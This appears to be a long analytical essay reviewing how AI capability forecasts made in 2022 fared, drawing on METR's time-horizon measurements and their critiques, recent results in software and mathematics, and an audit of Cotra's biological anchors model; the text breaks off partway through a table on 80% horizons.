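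METR first pays programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are self-contained and precisely specified, so a program can score the results. METR then gives the AI the same instructions, runs it six times on each task and checks the runs for cheating.

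It then fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the number of minutes a task takes a person and *p* is the AI's chance of success,

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*.

Here α describes how able the AI is, and β how fast its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which *p* is one half. The left side is then zero, so log₂ *t* = α/β and

time horizon = 2^(α/β).

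An AI with α = 3.6 and β = 0.6 has a horizon of 2⁶, or 64 minutes. The formula gives it a 77% chance of completing a 16-minute task and a 23% chance of completing one that takes a person a little over four hours. If a later version has α = 4.2 and the same β, its horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. Each 0.6 gain in ability therefore doubles the horizon, whether from one minute to two or from ten hours to twenty. This relationship is an assumption of the formula, and statisticians have since questioned it.

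The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and an AI usually finishes them several times faster than a person would. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's human testers were also new to each task, like a freelancer or a new employee. Someone who already knew the project would usually need less time, so an AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day of an experienced employee's work.

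### From 36 seconds to more than a working day

ChatGPT made it ordinary to talk to a computer and ask it for a few lines of code, but GPT-3.5's time horizon was only 36 seconds. GPT-4, released by OpenAI in March 2023, did well on many school and university exams. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) still puts its horizon at only 3.5 minutes, about as long as a person takes to look something up.

The horizon hardly moved over the next year, and GPT-4o reached about five minutes in May 2024. It then grew much faster with reasoning models. OpenAI released its first, o1, in late 2024, and when it released o3 in April 2025, the horizon was two hours, 24 times GPT-4o's. A model could now do a small programming job from start to finish, though METR noted that spring that AI still could not reliably do the work of a remote assistant.

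During 2025 and 2026, companies built these models into agents that write code, run it and correct it for hours at a time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached a METR time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, the longest that METR's tasks could then measure reliably.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
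|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 36 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
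| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | |

The intervals for the newest models are wide because few of the tasks are hard for them. A range of 5 to 66 hours gives only a rough idea of how good Opus 4.6 is. Cotra, who now works at METR, noted that of 19 software tasks METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. This result doesn't depend on fitting a curve, though it does depend on the estimates of how long the tasks take.

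### How fast the horizon doubled

A 40-hour horizon, the length of a working week, is a useful landmark. Reaching it from GPT-3.5's 36 seconds requires a 4,000-fold increase, or about 12 doublings. Claude Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon was 1,600 times GPT-3.5's, an increase of 10.6 doublings.

The average doubling time depends on the starting date. A little over 40 months passed between the releases of ChatGPT and Mythos Preview, or 3.8 months per doubling. That figure is probably too low, because OpenAI had offered developers an early version of GPT-3.5 since March 2022. Counting from then gives 4.6 months. At either pace, the horizon would have reached a working week in September or October 2026.

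These averages also mix two sets of tasks. METR measured GPT-3.5 only on its original 170 tasks, and later models on a revised set of 228. Growth looks faster on the revised set, because GPT-4's horizon fell by 35% when METR measured it again on those tasks, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. On the revised set alone, the horizon doubled 8.1 times in the 37 months from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, an average of once every 4.5 months. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was longer than 16 hours, all three averages should be shorter.

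METR's own estimates fit a trend through many models instead of comparing two.

| Models in the trend | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days, with original figures for models before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The horizon grew faster after 2023 than over the whole period on both sets of tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no comparable acceleration on a fourth, WeirdML V2, but had only about a year of earlier data to compare with.

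*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The new rate falls between METR's January figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. Because the tasks changed again, little can be concluded from the differences between these rates, but growth has clearly not stalled.

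### How well the measurements stand up

The most thorough criticism came in October from two statisticians at Berkeley, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Instead, they estimated that relationship from the data.

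Nguyen and Fithian found that the relationship between how long a task takes a person and how difficult it is for an AI is close to METR's formula over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A half-hour task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a three-minute one. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a small gain in ability, but needs a much larger gain for the next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to five hours. Their curve predicted success on held-out tasks better than METR's method on all twelve of their measures, mostly because it did better for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

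The leap from GPT-4o to o3 crossed most of the flat stretch, so some of that 24-fold growth required little improvement in ability, and the doubling times that include it are probably too short as a guide to ability. The flat stretch does not explain the later growth from o3's two hours to Mythos Preview's 16, because both models are well beyond 30 minutes. That growth was three doublings in just under twelve months, or 3.9 months each.

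Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, their results were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how ability has grown, even where a model's horizon in minutes is inaccurate.

METR had experimented with more flexible curves before this and found that they predicted no better than its formula. Nguyen and Fithian think this was because METR fitted a separate curve to each AI, which left too little data for each. METR has also defended the exponential trend. In its 2025 data, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and METR had seen no sign of the slowdown needed to justify an S-shaped curve.

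The human times are another weak point. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post from November, calculated how much such errors could affect the results. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction by the typical difference between two testers, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

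An error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor shifts the whole trend up or down without changing its slope, but an error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers. If it did, the recorded times for the longest tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than METR reports.

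The data are thinnest for very long tasks. The January revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of them. It said at the time that it needed more, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR responded to the shortage with the November update. Nguyen and Fithian caution that longer tasks may not follow the same pattern, since another flat stretch, or a steep one, could lie beyond the 30 hours that the older tasks covered.

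This evidence doesn't show that time horizons work for other kinds of job. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though with very different horizons. But for video understanding, the time a task took humans was a poor predictor of whether AI could do it. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economically useful tasks.

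### Software projects that take months

Some results from 2026 go far beyond METR's measured horizons. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt described giving AI agents two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of labour. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, with an hour or two of written guidance at the start and an occasional reminder to keep going. One of the resulting programs matched or nearly matched a large commercial product in some respects, though it had bugs and lacked some features. The code in both projects was of poor quality.

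Progress was easy to check in these projects. An agent can write tests, fix whatever fails and repeat this for days. A bad decision delays the project but does not ruin it. For software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas, Greenblatt put the 50% horizon in March 2026 at between a month and several years. That was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, and he had expected it to be only four times as long.

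The same agents did worse on work that needed ideas. Greenblatt also asked them to improve AI research that people had already optimised heavily. They made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, and spent much of their time on small adjustments. He thought their horizon on a typical task inside an AI company was two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. If both of his comparisons are right, one model's horizon can differ 40- to 60-fold between kinds of software work, so a single number leaves out most of what an employer would want to know.

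Cotra raises a different problem with horizons of weeks or months. Several people can't usefully split the job of fixing one small bug, but a month-long project divides fairly well into parts, and a project of several years always does. An AI that can reliably do two-week tasks might therefore manage much longer projects by dividing them among copies of itself. She doubts that this would work completely, since dividing up a six-month project well could itself take two months. If it works even in part, horizons could rise quickly from weeks to years without a matching gain in ability. A one-year horizon would then be weaker evidence of human-level intelligence than it sounds, though the AI would be just as valuable to the company that owned it.

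In January she had expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March she thought it would be over 100 hours on tasks like METR's.

### Mathematics

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard math problems with answers that a computer can check. OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 25% in December 2024. According to Todd, the best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

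A high benchmark score may partly reflect memorisation, because the answers are already known and similar problems may be in the training data. Todd had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having the new insights that research needs. Open problems are a better test of such insight, because they have no known solution for a model to have memorised.

The gap turned out to be small. In September AI also seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, though formal validation could take several years, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In November AI helped find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed and probably the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis are among the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics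 Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Before autumn 2026, mathematicians had solved only one of the seven.

In 2022 the most impressive AI result in mathematics was Minerva's 50% on competition questions for school students. AI has gone from there to the Riemann hypothesis in a little over four years. Few people who doubted the 2022 updates can have expected this. The implications for AGI are less clear, because a computer can often check a proof, as it can check a program, and companies can train models on large numbers of such problems. Success in mathematics is strong evidence that AI can reason at length about difficult material, but weaker evidence about work where nobody can be sure whether an answer is right.

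### The pace of AI research at Anthropic

Forecasters have long argued that timelines would shorten sharply once AI started to speed up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first detailed outside study of whether that speedup has begun. METR staff, equivalent to two and a half full-time workers, spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

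Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). If AI accounts for about 80% of that increase in speed, as METR guesses, it has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, the figure the AI Futures Project used.

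The estimate is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure for all developers together was 1.4. METR offers two explanations for that difference. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the gains since, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. METR is confident that AI contributed to the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably did too in late 2025.

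Outsiders cannot check the rest of the case, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration is clear only when the internal models are included.

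Press reports overstated the scope of METR's finding. AP (2026) wrote that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, but METR's estimate covers only ability on well-specified tasks. Even the narrower result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

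### What a forecaster would have expected in 2022

Nobody was measuring time horizons in 2022, so there are no forecasts of them to score. But someone who knew the long-run trend, a doubling every seven months, would have predicted that GPT-3.5's horizon of 36 seconds would grow to 32 minutes by April 2026, or to 75 minutes if we count from March 2022. Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, which is 13 to 30 times longer.

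Part of that difference may come from the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, since a steadily improving model would cross it quickly and come out with a much longer horizon. If we allow a factor of ten for this, AI is still ahead of the trend, but only by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The growth since o3 is harder to explain away, because there have been at least three doublings and the old trend would have produced only 1.7. So AI has kept up with the trend, and since 2025 has probably improved faster than the trend.

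GPT-4 is roughly what the 2022 updates implied. A Metaculus user who put weak AGI in 2028 expected a single model to converse, use common sense and do school mathematics within six years, and most of those abilities arrived within one year. Agents that can finish a day's programming came sooner than the general AI question's median of 2040 would suggest. People who gave that date must have expected such agents before then, but having them fourteen years before 2040 makes that date look late, unless the remaining steps are unusually slow.

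Results in mathematics went well beyond the updates. Christiano had thought even a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad unlikely by 2025, and nothing in the 2022 results pointed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis four years later.

Anthropic's faster research bears most directly on Cotra's update, because she expected TAI to come from automating AI research and gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030. For TAI to arrive that early, AI would have to be speeding up research noticeably by about now, and METR's estimate suggests that it is. But the speed-up could level off, and at 1.7 it is still far from automating the work. In METR's November tests, for instance, models designed new evaluations for its researchers, who found none of them useful.

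## Whether the reasons given in 2022 held up

A forecaster can get a date right by luck, so the 2022 updates deserve more trust if the arguments behind them also held up. Most forecasters never set out their arguments in enough detail to check, but Cotra did so twice. Her 2020 report modelled when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, and in August 2022 she explained why her median had moved from about 2050 to about 2040.

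### How the biological anchors model works

Cotra estimated the computation needed to train TAI by comparing it with natural processes that produced human intelligence. She called these comparisons biological anchors. Half of them start from the brain. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, thought the brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ calculations a second. It has about 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each synapse passes on a signal about once a second, and each signal counts as one calculation, the total is about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Cotra used 10¹⁶ because she assumed that engineers would do somewhat worse than evolution.

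Training a network takes far more computation than running it. The amount of training computation depends partly on how long the network must act before it gets feedback on its performance, which Cotra called the horizon. (This differs from METR's time horizon.) A network that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, while one that learns to run a company might not get it for years. Cotra made separate estimates for short, medium and long horizons, and added three anchors based on other comparisons.

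| Anchor | Calculations needed with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| What one brain computes while growing up, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| What all animal brains have computed since nerve cells evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

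The weights add up to 90%, which leaves 10% for the chance that none of the anchors is right.

Cotra then projected three trends. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three and a half years, up to a limit. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ calculations in 2020, and the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years until it equaled 1% of US output.

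The medium horizon, which has the largest weight, shows how these trends combine. At 2020 prices, 3 × 10³⁴ calculations would have cost $300 quadrillion, thousands of times the world's yearly output. By 2044 better algorithms would have cut the number of calculations a thousandfold, the most Cotra allowed for this anchor. The price would have halved 9.6 times, a fall of about 780-fold. The bill would then be

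$300 quadrillion / (1,000 × 780) ≈ $390 billion.

In 2044, 1% of US output would be about $430 billion, making it the first year in which somebody could pay for the training. The full model gave a later median, 2052, because it put a quarter of its weight on anchors that need thousands of times more computation. The model estimates when training becomes affordable, which Cotra used as a stand-in for when TAI would arrive. She discussed the model's structure in an interview for AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021).

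### The reasons Cotra gave in August 2022

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) listed a lower bar for TAI first among her reasons for an earlier date. The table compares her main reasons and cautions, including one from her replies to readers, with what has happened since.

| What Cotra said in 2022 | What has happened since | Did it hold up? |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier:** automating most AI research would be enough for TAI | AI has sped up progress at Anthropic, by METR's estimate, but is far from automating it | Promising, but untested |
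| **Earlier:** training on short tasks might be enough | Coding advanced fastest, as she expected, but companies also trained models on long chains of reasoning | Partly |
| **Earlier:** profitable products would draw more money into chips and research | A leading model now costs billions of dollars to develop | Yes |
| **Earlier:** deep learning had kept improving with scale | It has continued to improve | Yes |
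| **Earlier:** some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters expected | This happened repeatedly in later years | Yes |
| **Earlier:** computation in 2020 was nearly ten times cheaper than she had assumed | This corrected an error, so it made no prediction | Not applicable |
| **Later:** Chinchilla implied that a brain-sized network needs more data | Data has not stopped progress | Not so far |
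| **Later:** language models had surprisingly few valuable products | ChatGPT and coding agents followed | No |
| **Later:** spending could not keep rising fast for decades | It is still rising | Untested |

The case for the lower bar depends on what limits AI research. One reader objected that the record scores on MATH and MMLU had come from simple techniques and huge amounts of computation, so replacing human researchers with AI might speed up progress very little. METR's estimate that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic 1.7-fold is evidence against the strongest version of this objection. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, said he had expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025 but came to expect it to be a good deal faster, partly because AI had become more useful for AI research. But a 1.7-fold speedup does not show that the gains can continue once computation becomes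 the main constraint.

Cotra's argument about short tasks was more specific. In 2020 she thought TAI would need to learn new skills about as quickly as a person does. Training a model to do that looked expensive, because each training example would be a skill that takes a person hours or longer to learn. By 2022 she thought a slow-learning model could still automate much of AI research, because there was so much code to train it on. She expected fast learning to come later, after such models had greatly accelerated the field.

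Cotra was right that slow learning would not hold up progress in coding, though she may have been wrong about whether fast learning or a large speedup in AI research would come first. GPT-6 Astra worked out ARC Prize's unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people, when AI research had sped up only modestly. In 2022 Cotra had said that a similar feat, learning an unseen video game in a few hours, was the kind of evidence that would change her mind about fast learning.

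The correction for cheap computation, a factor of 9.4, amounts to about two and a half years at the pace her model assumed after 2025, so it accounts for roughly a quarter of the ten-year move in her median.

### Her reasons for caution

Running out of text looked like a serious obstacle in 2022. A reader of Cotra's post cited an estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of public text, while the median requirement in her model was 22 trillion data points. Two years later Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 12 trillion tokens, so the 3.2 trillion estimate was far too low.

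Her surprise at the lack of products also soon became a weaker reason for caution. She had in mind assistants that write emails and do simple shopping, and coding tools that excite people more than OpenAI's Codex did then. The coding tools have since arrived. Her December 2024 forecasts for 2025 were somewhat too high on benchmark scores and much too low on AI companies' revenue. However, high revenue does not show that AI has transformed the economy, and it is still unclear whether her caution about that was right.

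The limit on spending has not been tested, because the boom is still under way. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* counts only five companies that have been able to spend billions on developing a leading model, and judges that three of them have little to show for it. That leaves few companies to sustain another decade of rapid growth.

Regulation is another reason to expect later dates, but Cotra's model left it out because she had not tried to model outside events that might halt normal progress. Barnett thought this was a serious omission. In *Updating my AI timelines*, he still considered regulatory delay underrated, though he had become less sure how long it would last. So far regulation has not stopped companies from training larger models. It could affect how quickly people use AI more than how quickly AI improves. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* calls regulation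 a very strong argument for a long gap between AGI and its effects.

### The audit of the model's inputs

In Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model, AI can speed up AI research. Both models use effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. *Takeoff speeds update* (Crox, 2025) replaced Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) applied the results to Cotra's model.

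By Alexander's account, Cotra and Davidson assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and on the price of computation. Cotra, for example, projected that the largest training run in 2025 would cost $1 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 cost $400 million. They did not account for companies training each model for longer. Their large error was in algorithmic efficiency, which grew threefold a year instead of the 1.3-fold they had assumed. Over five years, that compounds to a 243-fold gain instead of less than fourfold.

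Cotra had based her rate mainly on one study, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She then lowered the rate because she thought researchers could improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on something as broad as TAI. Later research suggested instead that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks, because researchers have not yet used up the easy gains. Even without that reduction, her rate would have been about 1.7-fold a year, which was much too low.

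Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input. In August 2022, a reader asked whshe still believed that algorithmic progress had a doubling time of two and a half years, when newer data suggested one year. None of the reasons in her update was a straightforward increase in this rate. She therefore moved her date in the right direction without correcting the assumption most responsible for making it too late.

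The effect of the growth rate is easy to calculate:

years needed = log(factor to be gained) / log(growth per year).

A millionfold increase takes 10.8 years (6/0.556) at 3.6-fold growth a year and 5.8 years (6/1.029) at 10.7-fold. The table also gives the time for a ten-billionfold increase, roughly the gap between GPT-3's training run and 10³³ calculations. It includes the rates from Crox's own comparison, about 2.5 for Davidson's original model and 12 for the measurements.

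| Growth in effective compute per year | Years to gain a factor of one million | Years to gain a factor of ten billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 15.1 | 25.1 |
| 3.6-fold | 10.8 | 18.0 |
| 10.7-fold | 5.8 | 9.7 |
| 12-fold | 5.6 | 9.3 |

Counting from 2020, the slower of Alexander's two rates reaches 10³³ in 2038 and the faster one around 2030. The error was probably larger than his figures imply for the years after 2025, because Cotra's own assumptions for that period multiply to growth of only about 2.6-fold a year.

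Faster growth in computation also narrows the range of possible dates for AGI, as long as the growth lasts. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objected that her estimates of the computation needed spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude, so the model should hardly reduce anyone's uncertainty. Growing by 20 orders of magnitude takes 36 years at 3.6-fold a year, but 19 years at 10.7-fold.

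### How much of the 2030 date comes from the audit

With new inputs, Crox's version of Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030, instead of about 2040, for AI that can automate the whole economy. Alexander attributes the shift to the corrected growth rates, but Crox made two changes, and faster growth alone moved the date only to late 2034.

The rest came from a lower estimate of the compute needed for full automation. Crox judged that the best models of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the work of AI research. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to 100% takes a millionfold increase in effective compute. Crox applied that assumption to the 2024 models and estimated that full automation requires 2 × 10³², five thousand times less than Davidson's 10³⁶. He admitted that the 2.5% was hard to ground in evidence and considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible. His conservative scenario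 gives 2035.

Either way, the 2022 update looks too small. Even late 2034 is well before Cotra's median of 2040, and automating the whole economy is a harder target than hers. One of Crox's nearer-term predictions, that AI would barely speed up AI progress before 2028, was also too slow.

This result depends on the present boom lasting long enough. Crox expected the growth of computing to slow from about 2030, when each new generation of models would need data centres costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Electricity, chips and data would also limit growth. If TAI needs more computation than the boom can supply, it could be delayed by decades, and Cotra's warning about spending would prove to be her most important.

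A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had more or less fixed Cotra's answer in 2020, and that if she had found a faster rate for algorithms, she would have adjusted another input to keep the date respectable. The commenter pointed out that her 2022 update followed the mood around her, and that she attributed it more to thinking and conversation than to events. Alexander replied that she had little freedom over the input that mattered, because there was hardly any other research on it. The commenter answered that her several changes in 2022 show how many other inputs she could have adjusted.

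Cotra had raised the problem herself. She wrote that a large change would make her earlier work look worse, which gave her a motive to update too little, but that most of her friends already believed in short timelines, which pushed her to update too much. Nobody can measure either bias from outside. But her reasons about scaling, investment and benchmarks implied predictions that could have failed, and these mostly came true. That would be surprising if the reasons had only been rationalizations of the prevailing mood.

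### Did scaling continue, or did a new method take over?

The 2022 arguments were mostly about pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Larger networks, more text and more computation had produced better models, and forecasters expected this to continue. Since late 2024, however, much of the improvement has come from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason for longer before they answer. If these methods were a separate discovery, forecasters who relied on pretraining may have been lucky.

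There is a good case that reasoning models were a continuation, since they are pretrained language models with further training, and they too turn computation into ability. In Davidson's model, as Open Philanthropy describes it, every improvement in algorithms counts as extra effective compute, which would include a better training method. In 2022, Cotra's idea of simply enlarging language models already included a final stage of reinforcement learning, provided it needed far less data than pretraining. She also expected TAI to use search, as AlphaGo did.

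The pace of progress partly supports this reading. Greenblatt noted in August 2025 that companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and trained several models with much more computation than GPT-4, but there had been no very large jumps.

Some people also predicted the method in 2022. In *Scaling hypothesis revisited*, Gwern, a writer who had argued early for scaling, expected more from "inner-monologue techniques", in which a model writes out its thoughts. That September, Porby, a LessWrong writer, argued in *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* that nothing prevented models from spending more computation on some answers than on others, and that this might be the last breakthrough needed. Google's Minerva had already benefited from extra computation. It scored about 34% on MATH with a single attempt at each problem, and 50% when Google took the most common answer from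 many attempts.

The first argument for a new method is the change of pace. Alexander sees only two breaks in the trends of modern AI, and one is the faster growth of time horizons from about 2024, when companies began to let models use extra computation while answering. Cotra's model did not track that quantity. Crox left the new techniques out of his main calculation but thought they might raise the yearly gain in algorithms from threefold to tenfold or more. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* reports that reasoning models greatly excited people who already followed AI closely. Those people would have had less reason to be excited if the results had been a routine extension of earlier trends.

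Part of the apparent break may be an artefact of the scale, because Nguyen and Fithian found that time horizons rise easily between 2 and 30 minutes. That does not explain the results in mathematics. To settle the question, we would need to know how good models would be by now with pretraining alone, and no company has run that experiment.

The broad claim that more computation and better algorithms would keep producing more capable models has held up on both readings. The narrower claim that pretraining alone would be enough has not been shown, and the results of spring 2022 gave only hints of what reinforcement learning would add. PaLM was a good reason to expect rapid progress in general, but a forecaster who cited it as a reason to expect a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by 2026 would have been mostly lucky.

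### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky had rejected the whole approach in December 2021, in the essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) describes the long argument that followed. Yudkowsky's main example was Hans Moravec, a roboticist who predicted in 1988 that computers would match the brain's processing power in 2010 and that human-level AI would arrive with it. Moravec's hardware prediction was only two years off, but human-level AI did not arrive. Cotra thought he had failed to account for the computation needed for training. Yudkowsky thought there was a more basic mistake. Just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, he saw no reason why an artificial mind should need about as much computation as a biological one.

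He also doubted that a smooth trend could represent algorithmic progress, since a new paradigm might suddenly make AI much cheaper. Cotra's model would then predict AGI too late, because if existing methods could not produce it before the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

Defenders of the model replied that paradigms depend on hardware. Carl Shulman, a researcher who had advised Cotra, argued that people tend to find new methods once they have enough computation to experiment with, so hardware remains a useful guide. Paul Christiano compared natural and human designs, such as leaves and solar panels, and found that the natural ones usually perform better, but by a limited factor. That suggests the brain is a guide, within a few orders of magnitude, to how much computation a machine needs. Others pointed out that a new paradigm could just as easily take longer to arrive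 than Cotra thought.

Yudkowsky now regards his critique as clearly vindicated. He was right that 2050 was too late, and he said so when many informed people disagreed. Alexander accepts that much, but notes that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky described has appeared. Instead, existing methods improved faster than Cotra had assumed. Reasoning models are the best candidate for a new paradigm, but Alexander considers them too small a change to qualify.

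Kokotajlo's experience suggests that the structure of Cotra's model was sound. He recalls going through her spreadsheet at the time, replacing the inputs he disagreed with and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky objected that if the method could produce 2030 as easily as 2050, its users should admit that the intuition comes first. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions. Both points have some force, because the model could not settle which inputs were right but did show which facts to look for. When Epoch AI measured those facts, the results supported Kokotajlo's date over Cotra's.

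Yudkowsky was nearly right about the date but wrong about how AI would advance. He expected it sooner because somebody would find a new paradigm, but it has come sooner mainly through the old one. Cotra mostly anticipated this, though her date was too late even after her update. The source of progress matters for the years ahead because limits on money and electricity should slow it from about 2030 if it still depends mainly on larger training runs. If new methods can replace much of that computation, progress could continue past those limits, but the trends of 2022 would be a poor guide to how fast.

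## How reliable the systems are

The first argument that forecasters overreacted in 2022 is that AI systems that often succeed may still fail too often for anyone to trust them to work alone. A company that lets AI run its payroll, for example, needs it to succeed every month. Failures matter less in the search for a mathematical proof, where one success is enough because a computer can discard the failed attempts.

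### How small errors add up

Suppose a job has *n* steps, an agent gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent,

chance of finishing the job = *p*ⁿ.

An agent that gets 99% of steps right has a 90% chance of finishing 10 steps, a 37% chance of finishing 100 and less than a 1% chance of finishing 500. To finish 100 steps 99% of the time, it would have to get 99.99% of steps right, which means cutting its error rate a hundredfold.

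The formula underestimates the chance of success when an agent can notice its mistakes. If the agent catches and repairs nine in ten of them, only 0.1% of steps stay wrong, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises to 90%. Greenblatt's agents could work on software for days because they could run tests to find what was broken. The formula is more accurate when an agent has no way to find its mistakes.

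### The 80% time horizon

METR also reports the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. It comes from the same curve as the 50% horizon, except that the left side of METR's formula is now ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, instead of zero, so

80% horizon = 50% horizon / 2^(1.39/β).

The gap between the two horizons therefore depends only on β, which measures how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, the first estimates in February 2026 were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. This 14-fold gap implies a β of about 0.37. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, and Cotra gives the 50% figure as about 12 hours. The 80% figure probably changed less, because it depends on shorter tasks, of which METR has many more. An employer who wants four successes out of five can therefore give Opus 4.6 tasks only about a tenth as long as its 50%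 horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 36 seconds | 10 seconds | 3.6 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 37 seconds | 5.7 |
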